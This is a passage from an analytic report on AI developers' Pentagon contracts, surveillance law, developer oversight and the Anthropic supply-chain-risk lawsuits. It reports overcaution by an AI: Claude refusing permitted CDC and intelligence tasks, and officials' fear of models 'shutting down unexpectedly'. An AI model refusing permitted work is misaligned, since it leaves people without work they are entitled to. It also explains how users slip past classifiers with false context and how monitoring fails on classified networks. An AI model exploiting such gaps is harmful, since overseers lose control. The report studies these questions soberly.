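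On 5 June the Trump administration rescinded a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, along with its safeguards, and replaced it with NSPM-11. A contract tied to the law as it stood in February would preserve the old safeguards only if it referred to them, and OpenAI's excerpts do not. If the law becomes stricter, fixing the date does no harm, because the government must obey the new rule regardless of the contract. The known phrases from Google's and xAI's agreements give no date, so "lawful" in them presumably means lawful at the time of use.

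Finally, the government's own lawyers are the first to apply a contract's limits, and Tillipman warns that a contractor who disagrees with them may wait months or years for a decision. The usual procedure for contract disputes does not apply to an "other transaction" agreement unless the parties write it in. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated it, as with any contract.

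### What the law allows

Emil Michael defends the all-lawful-uses clause by arguing that the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says one reason it signed was that the Pentagon told it such surveillance was illegal. Both may be sincere, but Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the government does not count buying data about Americans as surveillance, however much it buys.

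The government's position depends on the difference between compelling a company to hand over records and paying for them. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it requires the government to get a warrant before compelling a phone company to disclose seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

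Neither case involved a purchase. Apps gather location data from phones, brokers sell it, and agencies buy it without a warrant. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency says it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using such data. No independent court has ruled on the practice, according to Laperruque, and the executive branch has never published its full legal reasoning. The purchases are lawful in the sense that no statute clearly forbids them and no judge has stopped them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse large amounts of purchased data may amount to mass surveillance, and the law does not currently prohibit it.

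OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, took a different view in public. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept contrasted her reply with a declassified government report from 2022 that describes such collection, including by the Defense Department. If Mulligan was stating OpenAI's understanding of the law, the company negotiated its first surveillance clause on a mistaken assumption. The additions of 2 March, which explicitly mention commercial data, appeared within days.

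In 2024 the House voted to change the rule by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying some kinds of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, but similar bills are pending.

Other rules restrict what the military may do with the data. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies, authorises the Pentagon to collect for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, not to monitor domestic politics for its own sake. This requirement of a foreign purpose limits the Pentagon, but it can be interpreted broadly. Just Security notes that the administration has labelled some foreign groups as terrorist, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, which creates an opening to investigate Americans with even slight connections to them. A 2024 framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive"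 commercial data, but each agency decides which of its datasets are sensitive.

Older rules were written on the assumption that analysis took a lot of labor. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, many of them in civil rights and anti-war groups. Later software could link records across datasets by name or telephone number. A language model can also read unsorted posts and reports, infer a writer's politics and sometimes identify an anonymous author. A few analysts could therefore profile a crowd, using data their agency may already have bought.

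### A protest under each contract

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a month of phone location data for an American city. An analyst selects several thousand phones that were near a protest and adds purchased browsing records and social media posts. The analyst then asks a model to name the phones' owners, summarise their political views and predict who will organise the next protest.

If the office only wants to watch a domestic movement, it probably lacks a lawful purpose. In that case the law already forbids the request, as does every agreement that limits the Pentagon to lawful uses. The agreements matter more if government lawyers approve the request because, for example, two of the organisers have exchanged messages with a foreign group on a terrorism list.

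**Google's leaked terms** would then probably permit it. Google could object that several thousand profiles amount to domestic mass surveillance, but on Bullock's reading the Pentagon would not have breached the terms. **xAI's terms**, as far as anyone has described them, also permit any lawful use. The same is true of the other companies in the May announcement, unless their contracts contain undisclosed limits.

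**OpenAI's text of 28 February** would probably permit the request too. The government could argue that data anyone can buy is not private information, and that a search limited to one protest is not "unconstrained".

With **the additions of 2 March**, the best reading is that OpenAI's contract forbids the request. The analyst chose these people because they attended, which is deliberate by any ordinary standard, and the second sentence expressly covers the use of commercial data. The wording is broader in one respect than the ban Anthropic fought for, because it omits the word "mass" and so could protect a single protester. Anthropic's ban would have depended on whether several thousand people count as "mass".

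The government could still argue that searching data it already holds is not surveillance because only the original collection counts, as it has long maintained in defending warrantless searches under FISA. The Intercept quotes Carson as doubting that the Pentagon would apply the word "surveillance" to dossiers assembled from databases. The reference to "use" of commercial data weakens that argument, but the opening words about applicable laws may revive it.

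The answer could also change if the analyst instead asks the model to map everyone who was near the two organisers' foreign contacts. If the protesters turn up in the results, the government can call the information on them incidental. The Pentagon could then claim to have kept its promise, even though the model might produce much the same profiles.

Which agency makes the request also matters. If the contract contains the exclusion that OpenAI described, the Defense Intelligence Agency could not make the request without a new agreement. Laperruque asks whether anything would prevent an intelligence agency from having another part of the Pentagon run the search for it. OpenAI has published no wording that would prevent this.

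## Can a developer tell whether its terms are being kept?

The analyst in the protest example would be working on a government network, possibly a classified one, and the model's developer would not ordinarily see the request. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet. Only people with security clearances may use them, and those people may not pass on what they learn. A developer therefore loses the methods it uses with commercial customers, such as reviewing flagged conversations or suspending an account, unless the government agrees to a substitute.

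### A contract and nothing else

Anthropic's position is the best documented because the company had to describe it in court. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only the monitor whose scores Anthropic cannot see. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in the deployment ends once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told the appeals court in Washington it has no "kill switch". Anthropic also cannot patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

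That leaves the company not knowing whether its tools were used even in some very public events. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Such use would not necessarily have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines, since officers may have approved every target. But if Amodei cannot find out whether the tools were used in that strike, he is unlikely to learn of their use in a database search that gets no publicity.

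The company could ask how its model is being used. An Anthropic executive apparently did so about one operation, and the government used the question as evidence against the company. According to Parloff's (2026) live account of the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that no company executive has any business questioning how and why the military uses the technology. Harlow said the executive had questioned the propriety of the use, but that the details were unsuitable for the public record. On his view, a developer that cannot see how its model is used should not ask either, so it has to rely on the customer to report its own breaches.

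A limit that exists only in the contract still has some value. The Pentagon employs lawyers and contracting officers who read the terms and tell users what they may do, and an employee who notices a breach has something definite to report. The Pentagon also fought hard to remove two limits that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, which suggests that officials expected the limits to constrain them anyway (although Michael claimed at the time that Anthropic could interfere with the model). The contract probably works best against careless users and worst against a deliberate decision by senior officials whose lawyers have approved it.

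### Monitoring and filters

OpenAI says it has done better than this. Its models run only in the cloud, inside a safety stack that it operates. The stack includes classifiers, usually smaller models that sort requests or answers into categories such as acceptable and suspicious. OpenAI claims this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

If the system works as described, it gives OpenAI an advantage. A request to name the people near a protest and summarise their politics looks like surveillance even without context, so a classifier could flag it. OpenAI could also update the classifier to catch new problems without training a new model.

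But someone at OpenAI has to see the result. In its statement, OpenAI has not said who reads its classifiers' output, whether they can block a request, or whether a cleared employee who sees a breach may tell the executives who would have to act on it, some of whom may lack clearances. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of its contract may answer these questions, but in early March the parties had apparently not settled them. Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. A three-month implementation period was supposed to resolve the technical details. OpenAI's confident statement of 28 February therefore at least partly described a plan. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that outsiders could not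 verify any of it and were being asked to trust the company.

Amodei doubted that such a plan could work. In the leaked memo to his staff, he wrote that approaches of this kind are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer, whether the data in front of it concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether the customers behind the data consented to its use. Users can often get around a refusal just by giving the model false information about the data.

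Amodei attacked a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised "for the tone". His percentages are a general impression, not a measurement. He also complained about a classifier offered to both developers by Palantir, the software company through which Anthropic served US agencies. That complaint may not apply to OpenAI, which is reportedly not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

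His main argument is harder to answer, and it also applies to classifiers that read only the text the model reads. Filters are most useful against requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. But whether a request crosses the red lines on surveillance and weapons depends on facts outside the conversation. A request to summarise 4,000 personal profiles may be worded identically whether the people are foreign soldiers or American students.

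This may explain why one phrase mattered so much in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. According to Amodei's memo, the Pentagon offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this "very suspicious" because the phrase matched the scenario that worried Anthropic most. If his account of the offer is accurate, he also had a practical reason to refuse, because a model is poorly placed to recognise this use and Anthropic would have had almost no protection against it without the phrase.

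### Cleared staff on site

To supply the missing context, OpenAI promises security-cleared engineers who help the government, and security-cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Someone who works alongside the users can learn where a dataset came from or who receives a list of targets.

But according to The Intercept, the contract places OpenAI's engineers in military commands to help government employees install and use the system. An engineer assigned to make the model useful to a command is badly placed to police it. Engineers also see only the offices where they work, and a clearance gives them access only to what they need for the job.

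The safety researchers are better candidates to provide oversight, but "in the loop" could mean anything from reviewing every flagged request to attending an occasional meeting. OpenAI has published no contract wording on what the researchers may see.

### Does cloud-only delivery rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that an autonomous weapon needs a model on board, and this is true of a drone that must find its own targets while an enemy jams its radio.

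Suppose instead that the model selects targets for a weapon it does not steer. Surveillance aircraft send images to a data centre, where a cloud model compares them with intelligence reports, decides which vehicles are missile launchers and lists their coordinates. Another program assigns each set of coordinates to a missile, which flies there using ordinary guidance. The missile carries no frontier model and needs no connection to one after launch. If the launchers are parked, a network delay of several seconds hardly matters.

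Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on what happens between the list and the launch. If an officer examines each target and decides to fire, a person has made the choice. If software passes the list straight to the missiles, the whole system selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even though OpenAI's model never leaves the cloud. This is the core of the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an officer who approves 200 targets at five seconds each.

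OpenAI's classifiers might detect a request to select targets, but the request can look the same whether an officer or a program receives the answer. To tell the difference, the company would need to know how the rest of the system works, and it doesn't learn that from delivering the model through the cloud.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The Decoder reported in March that the US military was using Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system during the Iran war, though it did not report that Claude sent targets to weapons without a person's approval. In August the *New York Times* described fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. The software on the weapon can therefore come from a different supplier than the model that picks the targets. Cloud-only delivery is a good safeguard against running OpenAI's model on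 a weapon that is out of radio contact, but it does little to stop the model from picking targets on a server and sending them to a weapon.

### Limits trained into the model

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it is the one safeguard a developer can keep on a closed network without the customer's help. Military buyers dislike it largely because it is built in, which means nobody can negotiate an exception during an operation.

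The government's preferred example is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. The California court's ruling does not describe those prompts, but a public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases, and safeguards meant for the general public could easily flag such questions as threats. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

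At the July hearing, Harlow argued that the incident still showed what the Pentagon fears, because a guardrail had blocked a permitted use. He said the same failure in a military setting could endanger troops and civilians. He added that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot do this with a model, and that every new version might contain another undisclosed limit. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this is true of every frontier developer.

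Harlow and Mongan can both be right. The Pentagon's own tests of each new model partly help, but they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

The government has examples besides the CDC. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, notes that the appeal record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic later resolved these problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The refused tasks look like ordinary intelligence work that neither red line forbids. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was using training to enforce its red lines, but they do show that trained limits can misfire, which might matter just as much to a commander waiting for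 an answer.

The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's fear seriously and held that training such restrictions into Claude amounts to "manipulating" the product under the statute at issue, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. A developer that relies on trained limits now takes a legal risk as well as a commercial one.

Buyers can also negotiate over refusals directly. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon, while OpenAI at first offered the same ChatGPT other users get, with the standard guardrails. The disputed OpenAI document would have gone further. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer,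 told The Intercept that this probably means "little or no safeguards".

She may be right, but a refusal rate depends on which requests the tester includes. A rate near zero shows that the product works as intended if the test contains only permitted tasks, such as translating an intercepted threat, but if the test also includes requests that cross OpenAI's red lines, it shows that the trained limits are gone. The document refers only to "national security problem sets" without describing them. OpenAI, which denies agreeing to the wording, says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". A better clause would specify the tests and list the requests that the model should still decline.

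### Ending the contract

OpenAI would have to discover a breach before it could terminate its contract over it, and termination may not stop the military's use of the model quickly. Harlow told the court in July that the department expected to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September, so the military was still using the model months after the relationship had collapsed.

A developer that runs its own cloud service could in principle cut the customer off immediately, but under the June presidential memorandum, agencies must prevent this. A developer that threatens to terminate is therefore mainly threatening to withhold future models.

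### What an audit could add

Some of the necessary records probably exist already, but the developer cannot read them. Setting up a secure environment for a military model includes tracking its users and their security conditions, according to a former defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Claude Gov's monitor also records its risk scores.

A cleared auditor, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or an outside body that both sides accept, could examine the logs on the classified network and tell the developer only how many breaches it found, if any, without describing any operation. Khlaaf wants independent assessment of AI risks because companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. A military that reports on its own compliance has a similar conflict.

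An auditor would need more than logs of prompts and answers, for the reasons Amodei gave. To check a limit on surveillance, the auditor would need to know where each dataset came from and whom it covers. To check a limit on weapons, the auditor would need a record of who approved each target, when, and after how long. Those facts are in other systems, if anyone records them. An auditor who had them could answer questions that the model and its classifiers cannot, but usually too late to prevent the breach.

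The Pentagon would have reasonable objections to an outside audit. A complete record of what American intelligence officers ask a model would be very valuable to foreign spies, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Officers might also avoid a useful tool if they expected outsiders to second-guess them. An audit also would not settle what the contract means, such as whether searching purchased data about protesters counts as "surveillance".

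OpenAI's published excerpts contain no right to an audit. The company said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of developers, cloud providers and officials, which would be a natural place to negotiate that right. OpenAI listed the group's subjects as emerging AI capabilities, privacy and national security challenges, and did not mention audits.

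## What can a government do to a developer that refuses?

A supplier that refuses a term in a government contract usually loses only the sale. But US officials can also bar the company from all federal contracts, remove its products from other companies' work for the government, or order it to supply what it has refused to sell. Each measure has its own legal test, and in 2026 judges had to decide, in two lawsuits brought by Anthropic, how strictly officials must follow some of those tests.

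### Buying elsewhere or ending the contract

No company has a right to a federal contract. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. An agency normally has to hold a competition, so its officials cannot exclude a company just because they dislike it, but they can require every bidder to accept an all-lawful-uses clause. A bidder may protest that the requirement is unnecessary, but reviewers usually defer to the agency's judgment of what it needs.

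The government can usually terminate an existing contract "for convenience", without accusing the developer of anything. It pays for completed work and the cost of winding down, but not the profit the developer expected on the rest. It can terminate for default only if the developer fails to perform, and a developer that keeps to the terms it signed does not default by rejecting new ones. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the right to terminate depends on the terms the parties agreed to.

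The First Amendment limits even these ordinary powers. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government may not end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on a public matter, unless its interests as a buyer outweigh the right to speak. At the July hearing in Anthropic's California case, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether the government could terminate a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote in her ruling that the law already forbids such a termination.

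### Debarment

Debarment protects agencies from dishonest or unreliable suppliers, and the regulations state that it is not for punishment. A debarred company cannot win new contracts anywhere in the executive branch, generally for up to three years. The official in charge needs evidence of fraud, a serious breach of contract or some other failing that casts doubt on whether the company is fit to be a contractor, and must first give the company the reasons and 30 days to respond.

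These rules are poorly suited to an open refusal, because a developer that announces in advance what it will not permit has deceived nobody and cannot have breached a term it never signed. President Trump's order of 27 February had a broader effect than a typical debarment, since it required every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with no end date and no chance for the company to respond.

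### Two laws on supply chain risk

A supply chain risk designation, by contrast, guards against tampering with a product the government relies on. Because the tamperer may be a foreign agent, Congress let officials act with less warning than debarment requires. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two such laws.

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a global technology industry. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". To exclude a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. Pentagon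 regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires similar findings, but the agency must also notify the supplier and give it 30 days to object. If there is an urgent national security need, the agency can act first and complete these steps afterwards.

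| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Technology covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
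| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

Neither law allows a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post of 27 February, which forbade the military's contractors to do any business with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department described the § 3252 designation much more narrowly, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The department said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

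As quoted in Anthropic's petition of 9 March, the § 4713 notice applied immediately to "[a]ll" of the company's products that meet the law's definition, and would last until the secretary lifted it in writing. Anthropic (2026) told the court that the accompanying determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March, ten days after the company sued. Challenges under § 4713 go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so the company needed two lawsuits.

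### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled on Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation together. For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties even without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have.

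The government also argued for the more lenient balancing test that courts use when an agency acts as an employer or buyer. Lin declined to apply it because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms go well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose under that test too, since it had no evidence that national security required such broad measures.

On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for contracts. The Constitution protects against that combination of harms, so the company was entitled to notice and a chance to reply beforehand unless there was real urgency. Anthropic could have used a reply to correct Under Secretary Michael, who mistakenly assumed in his memorandum that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

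Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, so in her view a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary", however stubborn it is. The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss a milder measure. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, prepared the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

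The government's later conduct made its fears less believable. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. It also conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

Lin's ruling leaves the § 4713 designation alone, because that was before the other court.

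### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had shown some sympathy for the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war. At the argument on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it. Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two cases.

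The government won 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion, Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant things like sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign technology, but Katsas read the word more broadly. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on the company's later petition. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The conservative site RedState reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Katsas called this a "certainty", not just a risk.

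Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story in myMotherLode. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered both necessary and authorised by the contract. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

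The Pentagon had not followed the required steps before acting, but the majority considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a legal analysis for contractors. The majority also found that the department had adequately shown that no milder measure would work.

Henderson read the statute differently, writing that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk that justifies blacklisting. The quotation appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report.

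The text gives some support to both readings. The statute puts "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific items before it. That favours Henderson. But Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume such a change is deliberate, which favours Katsas.

Katsas's reading is too broad. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, so all of them "manipulate" their products in his sense. Other parts of the statute must then limit the government's power, mainly the required findings that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would fail. If a court accepts thin evidence for those findings, the supplier has little protection. The government could reply that the other developers had accepted its terms and so were not designated. That may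 well reassure a developer that plans to keep accepting them, but not one that is considering a refusal.

### Can both rulings stand?

The two courts' rulings can be consistent because the statutes differ. An open refusal may fall outside a law about an *adversary* who *subverts* a system but within one about *any person* who *manipulates* a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The § 3252 designation remains blocked, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other agencies can still buy it.

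The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Katsas concluded that the designation before him resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. Different wording in the two procurement statutes cannot explain this disagreement, since both designations arose from the same dispute in the same week.

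One possible explanation is that the courts were judging different penalties. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that no statute allowed, both announced in posts that attacked Anthropic's ideology. Katsas reviewed a formal order that covered only the Pentagon's supply chain. The government could have imposed the ban and the boycott out of anger and still have wanted the order for ordinary contractual reasons. This explanation is coherent, but it requires treating Hegseth's post as largely separate from the paperwork he signed four days later to carry it out.

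The D.C. Circuit's treatment of the missing notice is also in tension with its 18 August decision in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which held that the Pentagon should have heard a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company". In the passage Lin's court quotes, judges "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have had no effect. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case concluded that a response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The cases may be distinguishable. Section 4713 has an exception for urgency, and the Pentagon had by then reconsidered the designation, although an agency that has already rejected a company's arguments can easily reject them again.

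### What outside groups told the courts

Many groups filed amicus briefs, which let non-parties advise a court. In California, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members had already used Anthropic's tools in building products for the government and did not know what the new rules required. They feared that officials could treat them the same way as Anthropic, without "findings or process". In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the penalties would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

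Anthropic's supporters at the D.C. Circuit included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google. The court's docket lists one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. He agreed with her that courts may review national security claims and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

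Thayer's concern is a strong reason to stop relying on a supplier, but a weaker reason to designate one that has offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor, unless the supplier's product also reaches the Pentagon through contractors. The government argued in California that it does, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this argument and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred firms.

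### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or failing that the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's due process cases, and that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power".

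A week later the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The full court normally rehears a case only if the decision conflicts with earlier ones or the question is exceptionally important. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in its opposition of 18 November, the government addresses the second ground by arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is difficult to make because the legal reading at issue could apply to any frontier developer.

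The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He notes that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court grants few such petitions. If it grants this one, it will probably vacate Katsas's ruling while it decides.

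### Ordering the company to supply

On 24 February Hegseth also threatened to force compliance under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that military orders could be filled before civilian ones. Its main tool is the **priority order**. If an official with power delegated by the president decides that the country's defence requires an order, any supplier capable of filling it must accept it and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The government pays for the order, and the Act protects the supplier from liability for other contracts it has to break. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. The powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

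A priority order would clearly apply to a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic had too few servers for all its customers, the Pentagon could use the order to be served first. But Anthropic was already willing to serve the Pentagon, and they disagreed only about the terms.

It is unclear whether a priority order could remove the two contractual limits. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the beginning. The government could reply that the phrase covers matters like price, and that a supplier should not be able to avoid a priority order by writing its objection into its standard contract. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no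 judge had to decide between these readings.

Forcing Anthropic to *alter* Claude would be harder. To remove trained refusals, the company would have to train a new model. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that a Claude without those refusals is a different product. The government would point out that Anthropic already trains special models for national security customers. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to require General Motors, a carmaker, to accept orders for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and did not contest the order in court.

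Anthropic would probably also claim that the First Amendment protects it from having to create a model that acts against its values. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the government found another way in before an appeals court could rule.

Compulsion also has practical drawbacks. The Act exempts employment contracts from priority orders, so the engineers could resign. If they stayed, the Pentagon would be relying on a model they had trained under protest. The government's lawyers already call frontier AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them properly, according to Fortune (2026), and that concern would be stronger for a model built by an unwilling supplier.

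If the Act does not authorise an order, the president cannot easily issue it on his own authority. In April 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared a strike would cut off supplies to troops in Korea. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this. At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met the conditions. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so officials could not use it today to take a model's weights.

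Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. The president would therefore be in a strong position when issuing an ordinary priority order for Claude, which the Act authorises. If a demand for retraining went beyond the Act, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, as Truman did.

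*Youngstown* gives a developer less protection when the president merely refuses to buy. Anthropic invoked the case against Trump's order to every agency, one of the few arguments it lost before Lin. She held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority over what agencies use. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, mainly because it punished speech and gave the company no hearing.

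### What the next supplier could face

Suppose another developer supplies a model to the Pentagon and will not let anyone use it to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It says so publicly, and its model refuses such requests.

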